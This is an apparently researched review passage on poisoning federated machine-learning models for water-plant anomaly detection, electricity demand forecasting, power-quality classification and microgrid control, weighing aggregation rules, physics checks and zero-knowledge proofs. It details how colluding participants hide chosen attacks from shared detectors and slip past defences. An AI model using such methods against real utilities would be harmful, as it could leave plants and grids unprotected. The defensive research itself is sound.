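| SWaT | Small working water treatment plant | 7 days | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | Small working distribution network | 14 days | 15 in 2 days |
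| BATADAL | Simulated distribution network of a city | 1 year | 14 |

The SWaT attacks involved real water and pumps. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* how they intercepted messages on the plant's network and altered the sensor values in them. In one attack, they made a tank appear too full, so the controller kept pumping water out while the real level fell below its low mark. Given enough time, this could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. The federated experiment took place on a single computer years after the attacks were recorded, and no plant ever ran the poisoned detector.

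The ten participants in the main experiment all hold data from one plant, recorded over less than three days. Nijsse and colleagues cut part of SWaT's normal record into ten consecutive slices of about six and a half hours and gave one to each participant. They describe this as a model of a utility that runs several sites of the same design, but even such sites would differ in wear, settings and demand. A single plant also changes over time. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which the signals at one testbed drifted so far between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. SWaT recordings now extend to March 2026, according to the *Summary of available datasets* from SUTD, the Singapore university that runs both testbeds, so a federation built from different years would be possible and a harder test.

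Using one plant makes the honest participants' data unusually similar, which should help robust aggregation. It also makes the experiment a weak test of the benefits of federation. Raising the number of honest participants from seven to ten left the detector's overall score unchanged.

### A third of the detections lost, with no change in the overall score

Three of the ten participants were malicious and worked together. In the attack Nijsse and colleagues call replay, the three added recordings of a few chosen SWaT attacks to their training data as if these were normal, so that the shared detector would miss those attacks.

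Recall ($R$) is the share of attack readings that raise an alarm, and precision ($P$) is the share of alarms that are correct. The usual summary, F1, combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Nijsse and colleagues also report targeted recall, which counts only readings from the attacks that the malicious participants chose to hide. The table gives means over 20 runs with plain averaging.

| Participants | F1 | Targeted recall | Recall on other attacks |
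|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest | 0.771 | 0.206 | 0.719 |
| Seven honest | 0.771 | 0.198 | 0.715 |
| Seven honest, three malicious | 0.773 | 0.133 | 0.711 |

A detector trained by the seven honest participants alone is the fair baseline for the poisoned one, because it separates the effect of the poison from the loss of three contributors. Against that baseline, targeted recall fell by a third, from 0.198 to 0.133, but F1 rose very slightly, so an operator who checked only F1 would have approved the poisoned detector.

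F1 is stable largely because of one long attack in the SWaT record. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that this attack lasted 598 minutes and every other attack less than 30. At one reading every five seconds, the long attack supplies about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack readings, or two thirds. A detector that caught only this attack and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of about 0.79, higher than the 0.77 in the table. A detector can therefore stop detecting several short attacks without any visible change in F1.

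Even without poisoning, the detector missed four out of five readings from the targeted attacks. Recall was also measured by reading, so it does not show how many attacks went completely unnoticed. That number matters more to an operator, since one alarm may be enough to start an investigation. The experiment shows that poisoning can make a weak detector worse at catching chosen attacks, but not how it would affect a good one.

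The damage was also uneven across the 20 runs. In 11 of them, targeted recall fell by at least one percentage point, with an average loss of 11.7 points. Judging by the averages in the table, the other nine runs combined lost almost nothing, probably because the detector already missed the chosen attacks in those runs and poisoning could not lower recall further.

Replay probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers measured recall on the same recordings they used for the poison. A real intruder would have to predict the readings a future attack would produce, possibly at a different plant. But poisoning did not require a recording of the attack. When the malicious participants instead shifted the pump and valve records in time, so that they no longer matched the flows, the average loss was 9.1 points in the ten runs with measurable damage. A detector trained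 on such mismatches may no longer flag them.

Evidence that the attack works comes almost entirely from SWaT. On WADI, replay lowered targeted recall only from 0.198 to 0.192, and the detector was poor to begin with, with an F1 of about 0.26. The data may partly explain this. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, the plant was unstable at times, and a 2019 release removed the affected readings, but Nijsse and colleagues used the 2017 release. In the BATADAL simulation, with two malicious participants among five, targeted recall fell from 0.337 to 0.323. The researchers ran only three trials on each of these datasets.

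### Seven rules against poisoned data

The next table compares the aggregation rules on SWaT under four kinds of training data corruption: replay, the time shift, shuffled pump and valve states, and small, attacker-optimised changes to the readings. Each result is an average over three runs, so small differences between rules mean little.

| Rule | Malicious updates accepted | Points of targeted recall lost |
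|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FoolsGold | 73% to 100% | 4.0 (time shift), 6.0 (optimised changes) |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

The median and norm clipping reduced the damage somewhat but kept every malicious update. Those updates came from ordinary training, so they lacked the extreme values that these rules are good at limiting. The honest participants were slices of the same plant, which should have made outliers easy to spot, so the rules would probably do worse among plants that differ.

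Krum rejected every malicious update, but the detector's performance still fell more than it did with plain averaging. Krum uses only one participant's update in each round, so the detector does not benefit from all the honest data. Nijsse and colleagues attribute the whole loss to this selection.

FLTrust was the best rule. In a longer series of 20 runs, replay did measurable damage under it in only five. Its clean reference data came from the same plant's record as the participants' data, so they suited every honest participant. One reference set would be unlikely to suit all the honest participants if they were ten different plants.

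The researchers then let the malicious participants train on honest data and tamper with the update instead. Plain averaging lost 7.1 points when they reversed the update's direction and 8.8 when they scaled it up. The median and the trimmed mean lost between 4 and 7 points. Krum lost about 14.6 points to participants that contributed no real training and 14.7 to updates designed to stay within the spread of honest ones. FLTrust again did best, losing at most 1.5 points, and FoolsGold resisted everything except the reversed updates.

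### Checking training data against the plant's physics

A process invariant is a physical condition that holds whenever a plant operates normally. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a valve that should be open when the tank it feeds is low. Engineers can write such rules from design drawings, but this is expensive and they miss many of them, so the paper presents a method that finds rules in operating logs. The method keeps only rules that held every time their conditions applied.

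Operators have used invariants to raise alarms while a plant runs. Nijsse and colleagues use them to decide whether a participant's data may contribute to training. Their most important invariant is the conservation of mass. For a tank with a constant cross-section $A$ and water level $L$,

$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = \sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows into and out of the tank. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the level should therefore change by

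$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(\sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}}\right)$$

If a tank with a cross-section of 1.25 square metres receives 1 litre of water a second and loses half a litre a second, it gains 2.5 litres in five seconds and its level should rise by 2 millimetres. In one of the recorded SWaT attacks, the intruder lowered a level reading by 1 millimetre a second while the tank was filling. In the example tank, the reading would fall by 5 millimetres in five seconds instead of rising by 2, and the 7-millimetre gap would expose the false reading.

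A second kind of invariant connects pumps and valves to flows. A running pump should produce roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump should produce none. Someone fabricating data can easily keep each sensor's readings within their normal range, but keeping all the levels, flows and pump states consistent with one another is much harder.

The software finds both kinds of relation by statistical analysis of a clean record. No real sensor fits them exactly, so each relation $j$ has a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$, set from the errors $r_j$ seen in normal operation:

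$$\varepsilon_j = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}\big(|r_j|\big)$$

$Q_{0.999}$ is the 99.9th percentile of the errors. Each row of training data is one reading of the whole plant. The coordinator excludes a participant for the round if more than 1% of its rows break at least one relation.

This check rejected none of the 25 honest data slices from the three records. It rejected every fabrication on SWaT and BATADAL that broke the relations between sensors. On WADI, the software found no reliable mass balance because the meters do not record all the water that consumers draw, and the check accepted 3% of batches with shifted pump and valve records and 23.5% of batches with inflated flows. On a fourth record, from a boiler and steam turbine, it found almost nothing to check and accepted everything. The method therefore depends on a process with many meters and a conserved quantity such as water.

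The 1% limit leaves little room for error. The worst honest slice broke the relations in 0.51% of its rows, so a limit of 0.5% would have rejected it. At 2%, almost every batch from an attacker who adapted to the check passed. These results come from a single plant, and another plant might need a different limit.

Ten different plants would also need ten sets of relations. Feng and colleagues assume that the log used to derive the relations contains no anomalies and suggest recording it while the plant is disconnected from the corporate network. In a federation, only the plant holds that log. An intruder who was already inside could supply a corrupted log that yields relations loose enough to let the poison through. The experiment avoided this problem because the relations came from a clean part of the record that all ten participants shared.

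### Which attacks the relations can catch

The check can exclude replayed data only if the original attack broke a relation visible in the plant's meter readings. Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke such a relation.

| Record and set of relations | Relations | Attacks covered | Attack rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, narrow | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% |
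| SWaT, wide | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% |

SWaT has 35 attacks here instead of 36 because two followed each other without a break. Most of the rise from 10% to 82% comes from the long attack, which drained water while a filter was being cleaned. That attack broke none of the five relations in the narrow set, but the wide set includes a balance for a tank further along the process, which the attack broke in 89% of its rows. The share of attacks covered rose from about a third to just over half.

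Nijsse and colleagues say they introduced the wide set after the narrow one missed this attack. An operator could not tune a check this way against attacks that have not happened yet. The wide set's coverage is therefore partly due to hindsight, although its extra relations did not cause any honest slice to fail.

Other work suggests that the ceiling on detection is real. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit by Geumhwan Cho in which relations mined from SWaT data flagged between 13 and 16 of the 36 attacks. Many of the remaining attacks affect parts of the plant without meters, or change readings no more than normal noise does.

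### How much damage the check prevented

The main test assumes an attacker who knows every relation and tolerance. The attacker starts with the poisoned data and changes the sensor readings as little as possible until the batch passes, leaving the recorded pump and valve states alone. These changes distort the attack pattern that the detector is supposed to learn, which weakens the poison. If the batch still fails, the coordinator excludes the participant.

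The researchers measure the benefit as the share of the original damage that disappears:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{checked}}}{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{poisoned}}}$$

Here $R$ is targeted recall, measured with honest participants only, with the check in place, and with unrestricted poisoning. With plain averaging and the wide set, it averaged 0.198, 0.186 and 0.133 respectively. The check therefore removed $1 - 0.012/0.065$, or about 82%, of the damage. When the attacker adapted the data but the coordinator excluded nobody, targeted recall was 0.171, so the distortion alone removed 58% of the damage.

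In pooled results for five of the seven rules, the check removed 78% of the accepted poison (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Distortion alone removed 55%. The check gave no reliable benefit with FoolsGold, and Krum accepted no poison for it to remove.

The coordinator still accepted 38 of 60 adapted batches and excluded an average of only 1.1 of the three attackers in each run. Removal was 19% to 40% in runs where it excluded no attackers, 75% to 86% where it excluded one, and 100% where it excluded all three.

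The removal figures use only runs in which poisoning lowered recall by at least one point, since a share of a near-zero loss would be meaningless. For plain averaging, this choice does not seem to have inflated the result, because the calculation above, which averages all 20 runs, also gives 82%. But it leaves few runs for some rules, such as five for FLTrust. The interval describes variation between runs on one plant's data, in which the researchers changed the attackers, their targets and the starting parameters. It does not measure how much the result would vary between plants.

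The benefit was much less convincing under the narrow set, which the researchers chose before they knew what it would miss. Removal was 58% with the check and 48% from distortion alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The narrow set excluded an attacker in only three of the 20 runs. The claim that exclusion adds protection therefore depends on the wide set.

The adaptive attacker was not especially skilled either. In one adapted batch, a flow meter reads −62 cubic metres an hour, although SWaT produces only about 1.1 cubic metres of treated water an hour. The defence could easily catch such values with a simple limit on each sensor's range. But a better attacker would avoid them and would optimise the poison within the permitted relations from the start, instead of repairing it afterwards. Nijsse and colleagues did not test that attacker, or one who also shapes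 the update to evade the aggregation rule.

Some poisoned data needs no repair to pass the check. Cutting honest telemetry into segments and reordering them broke a relation in only 0.12% to 0.36% of rows, because each segment was physically sound. The check also accepted every participant that trained on honest data but tampered with the update, so a federation would also need a robust aggregation rule.

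### Proving the check without revealing the data

If plants had to send their telemetry to the coordinator for inspection, they would lose the confidentiality that led them to use federated learning. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this. As *ZKBoost* (2026) explains, such a proof lets one party convince another that it knows secret data satisfying a public statement, without revealing the data. The prover usually first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the prover to the data but keeps them hidden.

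In the version Nijsse and colleagues built, the participant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows. The coordinator then sends an unpredictable number that selects 32 of them. The participant returns a proof that the 32 rows belong to the committed batch and that at most one breaks a relation. Because the selection comes after the commitment, the participant cannot prepare only the rows the coordinator will check.

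Producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on an Apple M3 Pro computer. The proof is 806 bytes, and the coordinator can verify it in 0.29 seconds. These requirements are small for a workstation at a water plant, although the memory may be too much for a small industrial gateway. Honest batches passed in 98.5% of trials. If ten honest plants each sent one proof in each of 25 rounds, about four of the 250 would fail, and each failure would exclude a plant for one round.

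The proof caught 99.8% of batches with replayed attacks or shifted pump and valve records, but these were crude fabrications in which more than a fifth of the rows broke a relation. Sampling works much less well near the 1% limit. If a share $p$ of the rows break a relation, the chance that a batch passes is approximately

$$(1-p)^{32} + 32\,p\,(1-p)^{31}$$

This is 87% at 2%, twice the limit, and still 52% at 5%. The 78% removal came from checking every row, so it does not apply to the sampled proof. To come close to it, a participant would have to prove many more rows, which would take more computation.

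The public program that verifies the proof includes the relations, so the coordinator can learn how a plant's tanks and pumps are connected even though it sees no readings. When a proof fails, the coordinator does not learn which relation was broken, so it cannot tell a faulty flow meter from an attack.

### Nothing ties the update to the checked data

The most serious weakness is that the protocol does not show that a participant's update came from the batch of data that was checked. A malicious participant can commit honest telemetry, pass the check, and then train on poisoned data. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this, and their 78% result assumes that every participant trains on the data it submitted for checking.

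A zero-knowledge proof of training would close the gap. *ZKBoost* defines it as a proof that the prover knows a data set from which a given training method produces a given model, and applies it to a method based on decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a protocol that ties a fine-tuned language model to a committed data set and an agreed training program. For neural networks, the main obstacle is the amount of computation. The water-plant proof involves about 298,000 elementary equations, whereas Nijsse and colleagues estimate that a single step of neural network training would involve billions. They suggest that the coordinator could instead audit randomly selected rounds by repeating the training, but the plant would have to reveal its data for those rounds.

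Proofs that need less computation also cover less. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses proofs that a participant's similarity scores come from the update it committed to. These help a coordinator apply a robust rule to hidden updates, but they don't show what data produced the updates. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a federation demand proofs of chosen properties, such as a participant's model having a sufficiently low error on its committed data. A water federation could combine these proofs with the physics check, but a targeted attack would probably still pass. The poisoned detector in the SWaT experiment had the same F1 as the honest one, and a model trained on both honest and poisoned data can still reconstruct the honest part well.

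George and colleagues also note that a proof about committed data does not show that the data are genuine. They suggest that participants register their commitments when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same data, and that digital signatures could provide evidence of origin. If each sensor signed and dated its readings, an intruder could not invent telemetry or rearrange old recordings without detection. However, false readings from a sensor the intruder had tampered with would still carry valid signatures, and only checking whether they were physically consistent with other sensors' readings could reveal the fraud.

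## Demand forecasting, fault monitoring and microgrid control in electricity grids

The shared detector in the water-plant study could only raise alarms. In electricity grids, researchers propose shared models for a wider range of tasks, including controlling equipment. In *Federated Learning for Smart Grid*, Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024) list uses at every stage of supply, including forecasts of solar and wind output, fault detection and voltage control on the lines, and demand forecasts for customers.

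A household demand forecast affects equipment only indirectly, because an operator decides what to do with it. A model that classifies electrical disturbances has a more direct effect, since engineers use it to find faults. An agent that runs a microgrid controls batteries and breakers itself. There has been little research on poisoning in any of these roles. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids and found that most research concerns false inputs to a trained model. They attribute this to an assumption that training is secure.

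### What smart meters train

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses, often every half hour. A forecasting model takes recent readings and predicts the next ones. Nobody has to label the data, because each new reading is the value that an earlier forecast tried to predict. The readings also show when people are at home and when they sleep, which is the main argument for keeping the data in the house.

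Keeping the readings at home does not fully protect them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, show that an attacker who obtains a household's gradient can reconstruct the consumption data behind it in ten iterations. They therefore combine the updates under encryption and replace the coordinator with small, randomly chosen groups of households that average their models with one another. They tested the method on 30 households from an Irish trial that recorded electricity use in more than 5,000 homes and businesses.

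Dong and colleagues argue that random groups also resist poisoning, because a malicious household takes part less often and its effects do not accumulate. This is doubtful if the groups use plain averages. If all 30 households take part in every round, a malicious one has a thirtieth of the weight each time. If each round instead uses a random group of five, it takes part in a sixth of the rounds with a fifth of the weight, so its average weight is still a thirtieth.

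### One bad participant in ten doubles the forecast error

Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured how much poisoning harms a federated load forecast. They divided a year of half-hourly readings from 210 customers of Ausgrid, an electricity distributor in eastern Australia, at random among ten participants. Each participant held about 21 customers' worth of data, so it was more like a neighbourhood hub than a single meter. The coordinator averaged the participants' gradients after every training step.

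Husnoo and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between forecast and actual use as a percentage of actual use. With ten honest participants, the error was 9.7%. They then had one, two or three participants corrupt either their training data or their updates to make the forecasts worse in general. The table gives averages over five runs, and the columns headed "signs only" show the results with their proposed defence.

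| Malicious participants | Poisoned data, plain average | Poisoned data, signs only | Poisoned updates, plain average | Poisoned updates, signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 18.2% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 25.7% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 38.9% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 14.1% |

One malicious participant roughly doubled the error and three quadrupled it. The exact figures deserve some caution because a further test gave an odd result. When two participants colluded and combined both methods, the error rose only to 19.3%, less than when two participants used either method alone. Husnoo and colleagues do not explain why.

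In the proposed defence, each participant sends only the sign of each entry in its gradient, +1 or −1, and the coordinator adopts the majority sign. In the running example of ten participants, the attacker sends −1 instead of −19 and loses the vote nine to one.

The vote is less secure when honest participants disagree. If seven honest participants split four to three on a parameter, three malicious ones can join the minority and reverse the result, six to four. Husnoo and colleagues shuffled the customers before dividing them, so their honest participants were probably much more alike than a district of flats and a district of houses with electric heating would be.

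Participants add privacy noise to their signs and encrypt them, and the coordinator adds up the encrypted values. The paper describes no check that each participant has encrypted a +1 or a −1. Without one, a participant could encrypt −1,000 and outvote all the others, as it could with a plain average.

### How a forecast error reaches the power stations

Husnoo and colleagues measured only forecast error and did not simulate a grid. Their percentages cannot be converted directly into a shortfall in megawatts, because the measure ignores the direction of each error. Suppose two households each use 2 kilowatts. If the model predicts 1.2 for one and 2.8 for the other, the average error is 40% but the predicted total is exactly right. If it predicts 1.2 for both, the average error is still 40%, but the predicted total is 1.6 kilowatts too low. Errors from thousands of separate household models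 would tend to partly cancel, but a corrupted shared model can push every household's forecast in the same direction.

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and many power stations need hours to start. A grid operator, or the market it runs, therefore uses forecasts to decide a day ahead which stations will run. To cover forecast errors and breakdowns, the operator also buys reserve, which is capacity that can change its output at short notice. Nearer the time, it dispatches the stations by telling each one how much to produce.

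In a hypothetical example, a region's electricity demand peaks at 500 megawatts in the evening. Households account for 200 megawatts of this, which the grid operator forecasts using the shared model. The operator forecasts the other 300 megawatts correctly by other means and holds 30 megawatts of reserve against forecast errors.

| Household forecast | Generation scheduled | Actual demand | Result |
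|---|---|---|---|
| 160 MW (20% too low) | 460 MW | 500 MW | 40 MW short, of which reserve covers 30 |
| 200 MW (correct) | 500 MW | 500 MW | In balance |
| 240 MW (20% too high) | 540 MW | 500 MW | 40 MW scheduled for nothing |

In the first case the operator has to find another 10 megawatts from neighbouring regions or fast-starting generators. If it cannot, it has to disconnect customers (load shedding). In the third case nobody loses power, but power stations run or stand by unnecessarily. Agah and colleagues describe the same two outcomes. Their evidence comes from false weather data fed to an already trained forecasting model, where an error of even one degree can shift the forecast a great deal. An operator would respond in the same way to a forecast from a poisoned model.

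Forecast errors can keep raising costs after they stop, because operators commonly decide how much reserve to hold from past errors. After some weeks of 40-megawatt errors, the operator in the example would have reason to hold at least 40 megawatts of reserve instead of 30, and customers would pay for the extra reserve until the forecasting record improved.

The operator would soon notice an attack this crude, because it meters total demand and would see the same gap every evening. Husnoo and colleagues also point out that training can be done offline, so an operator has time to test each new model against recent readings before using it. A model that forecast demand accurately on ordinary days and underestimated it only in a severe cold spell would be harder to catch, and would cause harm when spare capacity was scarcest. Husnoo and colleagues did not include such a targeted attack in their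 experiment.

### Forecasts that help a feeder under attack

Accurate forecasts can also reveal an attack on the grid. Pereira, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Forecasting for Strengthening Grid Reliability and Enabling Markets for Resilience*, simulated an attack on a real low-voltage network in Madeira with 88 connection points, each representing a house with rooftop solar panels. In the simulation, an intruder hacks the inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, and shuts them all down at 12:30, near the peak of solar output. The 2025 attack on Poland's energy sites makes this scenario more plausible.

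The researchers trained four models by plain federated averaging to forecast demand and solar output a day and an hour ahead. The training data came from 12 homes on the island, whose profiles the researchers assigned at random to the 88 points. The network's operator compares the forecasts with the power the network actually draws from the main grid and treats a large gap as a sign of attack.

Before the attack, the network drew 5.4 kilowatts. With no solar output, it drew 47.2 kilowatts. The operator then ran a local market in which households had offered to cut 20% to 40% of their demand, and this reduced the draw to about 29 kilowatts. Pereira and colleagues calculated these figures by simulating the network, rather than inferring the reduction from forecast accuracy. They used an AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to run a network given the physical laws that govern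 voltages and currents.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from federation, because Pereira and colleagues did not compare the federated forecasts with central or local ones. They also did not report how often the method misses attacks or raises false alarms. They give results for a single moment of a total shutdown, which is about the easiest attack to notice. They suggest that the response could prevent unstable frequency and cascading failures on the wider grid, but they did not simulate it.

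All the participants in this study were honest. A poisoned forecast could hide an attack or cause a false alarm, because the alarm depends on the gap between forecast and measurement. If the shared model predicted a draw of 47 kilowatts at noon, the shutdown would produce no gap and the operator would see nothing wrong. If the model predicted far too little on a normal day, the operator might ask households to cut their demand in response to an attack that had not happened.

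### A disturbance classifier and a rule based on length

The voltage in a grid should rise and fall in a smooth wave, 60 times a second in North America. Power-quality monitoring detects departures from that wave. A dip is a short fall in voltage, and a transient is a brief disturbance such as a spike. A harmonic is an extra wave at a multiple of the normal frequency. Harmonics often come from electronic equipment and can overheat cables and transformers over time.

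Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, trained a shared classifier to sort voltage recordings into five classes: normal, third harmonic, fifth harmonic, dip and transient. They divided about 9,600 recordings, each covering two cycles of the wave, unevenly among ten local data centres, which they call nodes. Some nodes had no recordings from certain classes. Six, eight or all ten nodes took part in each round.

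They also proposed a robust aggregation rule. The coordinator calculates the norm of each participant's model, the same measure of length that norm clipping uses. It discards the model with the largest norm and the one with the smallest, and averages the rest to obtain $w_a$. It then moves the shared model a tenth of the way towards that average:

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1\,w_a$$

The rule checks norms because an attacker often enlarges its model so that it still has an effect after averaging, which makes the norm unusually large. A very small norm may mean that a participant barely trained. Unlike the trimmed mean, the rule accepts or rejects each model as a whole. It also needs no cap, unlike norm clipping.

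The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the test recordings when there was no attacker. The rule also defeated an earlier attack that enlarges its models, except when three of the ten nodes were malicious and six nodes took part in each round.

The rule has an obvious weakness because a norm measures length but not direction. In a model with only two parameters, an honest version with the values 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. A malicious version with the values 30 and 40 has a norm of 50, so the coordinator discards it. But another malicious version with the values 4 and −3 also has a norm of 5, so the coordinator averages it with the rest.

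Zhang and Sikdar designed an attack that exploited this weakness. The malicious nodes trained the classifier to label third harmonics as transients but still recognise everything else, and they kept the norm of their models close to that of an honest one. The attack failed with a single malicious node. When two of the ten nodes were malicious and six nodes took part in each round, the shared model mislabelled an average of 77.4% of third harmonics over 100 rounds, while classifying more than 99% of the other recordings correctly. In a run with three malicious nodes, it eventually labelled every third harmonic as a transient and made no other mistakes.

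The figure of two malicious nodes in ten may understate the share the attack needed. The researchers made sure that at least one malicious node took part in each six-node round, whether the attacker controlled one node or two. If the second often joined by chance, the attacker's share of a typical round was larger than a fifth.

The older trimmed mean worked better against this attack. The attack's success rate fell to 19.9% with two malicious nodes and 55.7% with three, again with six nodes in each round. The attack failed completely when all ten nodes took part, as ten utilities would. With all ten taking part and two of them malicious, the norm-based rule accepted the malicious models in 99% of cases.

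A different attack reversed the ranking. Zhang and Sikdar took the 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues, which was designed to defeat rules such as the trimmed mean, and adapted it to cause one chosen error. With three malicious nodes and six in each round, it succeeded 87.9% of the time against the trimmed mean and 80.7% against the norm-based rule. A coordinator that chose either rule because it had stopped one attack would have been vulnerable to the other.

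Testing would catch this damage more easily than the damage in the water-plant study, where the overall score did not change. Here, the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 100% to between 85% and 90%, and scoring each class separately would show that the third harmonics were affected. The coordinator would need its own labelled recordings to run these tests, and Zhang and Sikdar suggest keeping such a set.

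The experiment measured only wrong labels and did not simulate a grid, so it did not test the paper's claim that attacks on shared grid models could lead to errors in power-flow analysis and even blackouts. Mislabelling a steady harmonic as a brief spike would more likely send an engineer looking for the cause of a spike while the harmonic goes on heating a transformer. The same kind of error would be more dangerous in a model that controls when a circuit breaker opens.

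### Microgrids that learn when to disconnect

A microgrid is a local network with its own generators, and often batteries, that can disconnect from its neighbours and run alone (islanding). In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (June 2026), Peivand and Nosratabadi proposed a shared controller for four connected microgrids. They simulated each one first as the IEEE 30-bus system and then as the IEEE 118-bus system, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators or customers connect. Both systems are standard test networks in grid research, but they represent transmission networks and are larger than most real microgrids.

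The controller is meant to resist false data injection, in which an intruder falsifies measurements so that the control software misjudges the state of the network. Each microgrid has an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. At every step it decides four things:

- how far to adjust the electrical properties of certain lines
- how much to charge or discharge the batteries
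- how much power to exchange with neighbouring microgrids
- whether to disconnect from them.

The first three also have a defensive purpose. An intruder who knows how the network behaves can calculate false measurements that look consistent. If the agent keeps changing the network, measurements calculated for its old state no longer fit and are easier to detect. The reward falls when costs rise, voltages leave their permitted range, customers lose supply or the agent raises false alarms.

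The microgrids jointly train only the agent's encoder, the part of the neural network that turns measurements into a summary of the situation. Each microgrid keeps private the part that turns this summary into actions, so it does not reveal where its batteries and special devices are. A malicious participant cannot directly rewrite another microgrid's actions, but it could still corrupt the summary on which every microgrid bases them.

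### Weighting by reward

The coordinator first applies a trimmed mean, which with four participants removes the highest and lowest value for each parameter and leaves two. It also gives each participant a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{R_i\,q_i}{\sum_j R_j\,q_j}, \qquad q_i = F1_i \times (1 - \text{FPR}_i)$$

$R_i$ is the average reward of participant $i$, F1 combines recall and precision as in the water-plant study, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of attack-free steps on which the participant's detector raises an alarm. A microgrid that performs badly or raises many false alarms loses influence. The published formula does not make clear how the two stages fit together. Read literally, it multiplies one trimmed mean by weights that add up to one, which would leave the mean unchanged, so the weights presumably apply to the values left after trimming.

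The greater problem is that each participant calculates the reward and detection score it sends to the coordinator with its update. Suppose three honest microgrids each report a reward of 1,000 and a score of 0.6, and a malicious one reports 10,000 and a perfect score of 1. Multiplying reward by score gives the malicious microgrid 10,000 out of a total of 11,800, or about 85% of the weight. Trimming would still remove extreme values from its update, but its values within the honest range would carry most of the weight. Federated averaging has the same weakness when participants report their own record counts.

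Even the operator of an honest microgrid might not be able to calculate its score, because identifying false alarms requires knowing when the microgrid was under attack. The simulation provides this information because it generates the attacks, but a real operator often learns it much later or never.

Peivand and Nosratabadi also cite a proof that training converges if fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious. Their experiment has four microgrids, so a single malicious one would already make up a quarter, and the proof would not apply. The participants also add random noise to their updates for privacy, and an attacker can use such noise to hide a malicious update.

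### What the 98.62% measures

The study's main result is a 98.62% reduction in "aggregation error" compared with plain averaging. This error is the distance between the parameter update the coordinator calculates and the one it would have calculated from honest participants alone. It does not measure how many attacks the controller missed or how many customers lost power.

Plain averaging is also easy to beat in this test, because the poisoned updates lay between about 22 and 131 times the length of a normal honest update away from the honest reference. In the running example with ten participants, the attacker's −19 caused an error of 2 in the plain average and 0.025 in the trimmed mean, a reduction of 98.75%, while the median had no error. The older rules therefore achieve a reduction of this size against extreme updates. Such a reduction does not show how the new rule would cope with a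 participant that stays within the honest range.

Peivand and Nosratabadi also compared complete controllers trained with different rules, apparently without poisoned updates. On the 118-bus system, reward weighting gave a lower average reward (979.5) than plain averaging (1,083.2) or Krum (1,114.3). But it reduced false alarms in some places, including one microgrid that had 520 with reward weighting and 914 with the median.

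### Voltage and lost supply, but not under poisoning

Unlike the studies of forecasting and power-quality attacks, this one includes a physical model of the grid. An AC power-flow calculation gives the voltage at every bus at each step, and the researchers recorded the energy that customers lost when a microgrid disconnected. The table compares federated agents with agents that trained alone, both on the 118-bus system under false data attacks.

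| | Trained alone | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 54.56% | 55.28% |
| False-positive rate | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Times a microgrid disconnected | 2,811 | 4,649 |
| Share of these during a real attack | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Energy not supplied | 1.79 MWh | 2.97 MWh |
| Recall lost on an unfamiliar microgrid | 5.36 points | 1.61 points |

The last row shows the clearest benefit of federation. A federated agent loses much less of its ability to detect attacks when an operator moves it to a microgrid where it has not trained, which would help when a new member joins. Where the agents had trained, recall hardly improved, and they disconnected far more often. Peivand and Nosratabadi regard the extra disconnections as mostly justified, because the share of all disconnections that coincided with real attacks rose slightly. But the number that did not coincide with an attack also rose, from about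 660 to 1,030.

The disconnections did not cause wider problems in the simulation. The lowest voltage in neighbouring microgrids was 94.3% of its nominal value, just above the permitted minimum of 94%. A neighbour disconnected at the same time in about a fifth of cases.

The researchers measured voltage and lost supply under false data attacks, but not with a malicious participant in the federation. For the poisoned updates, they reported only the aggregation error. The harm from a poisoned controller is therefore an inference, although a plausible one. An encoder that made normal conditions look like an attack could lead all four microgrids to disconnect and shed load. Running the same simulation with a controller trained on poisoned updates could test this.

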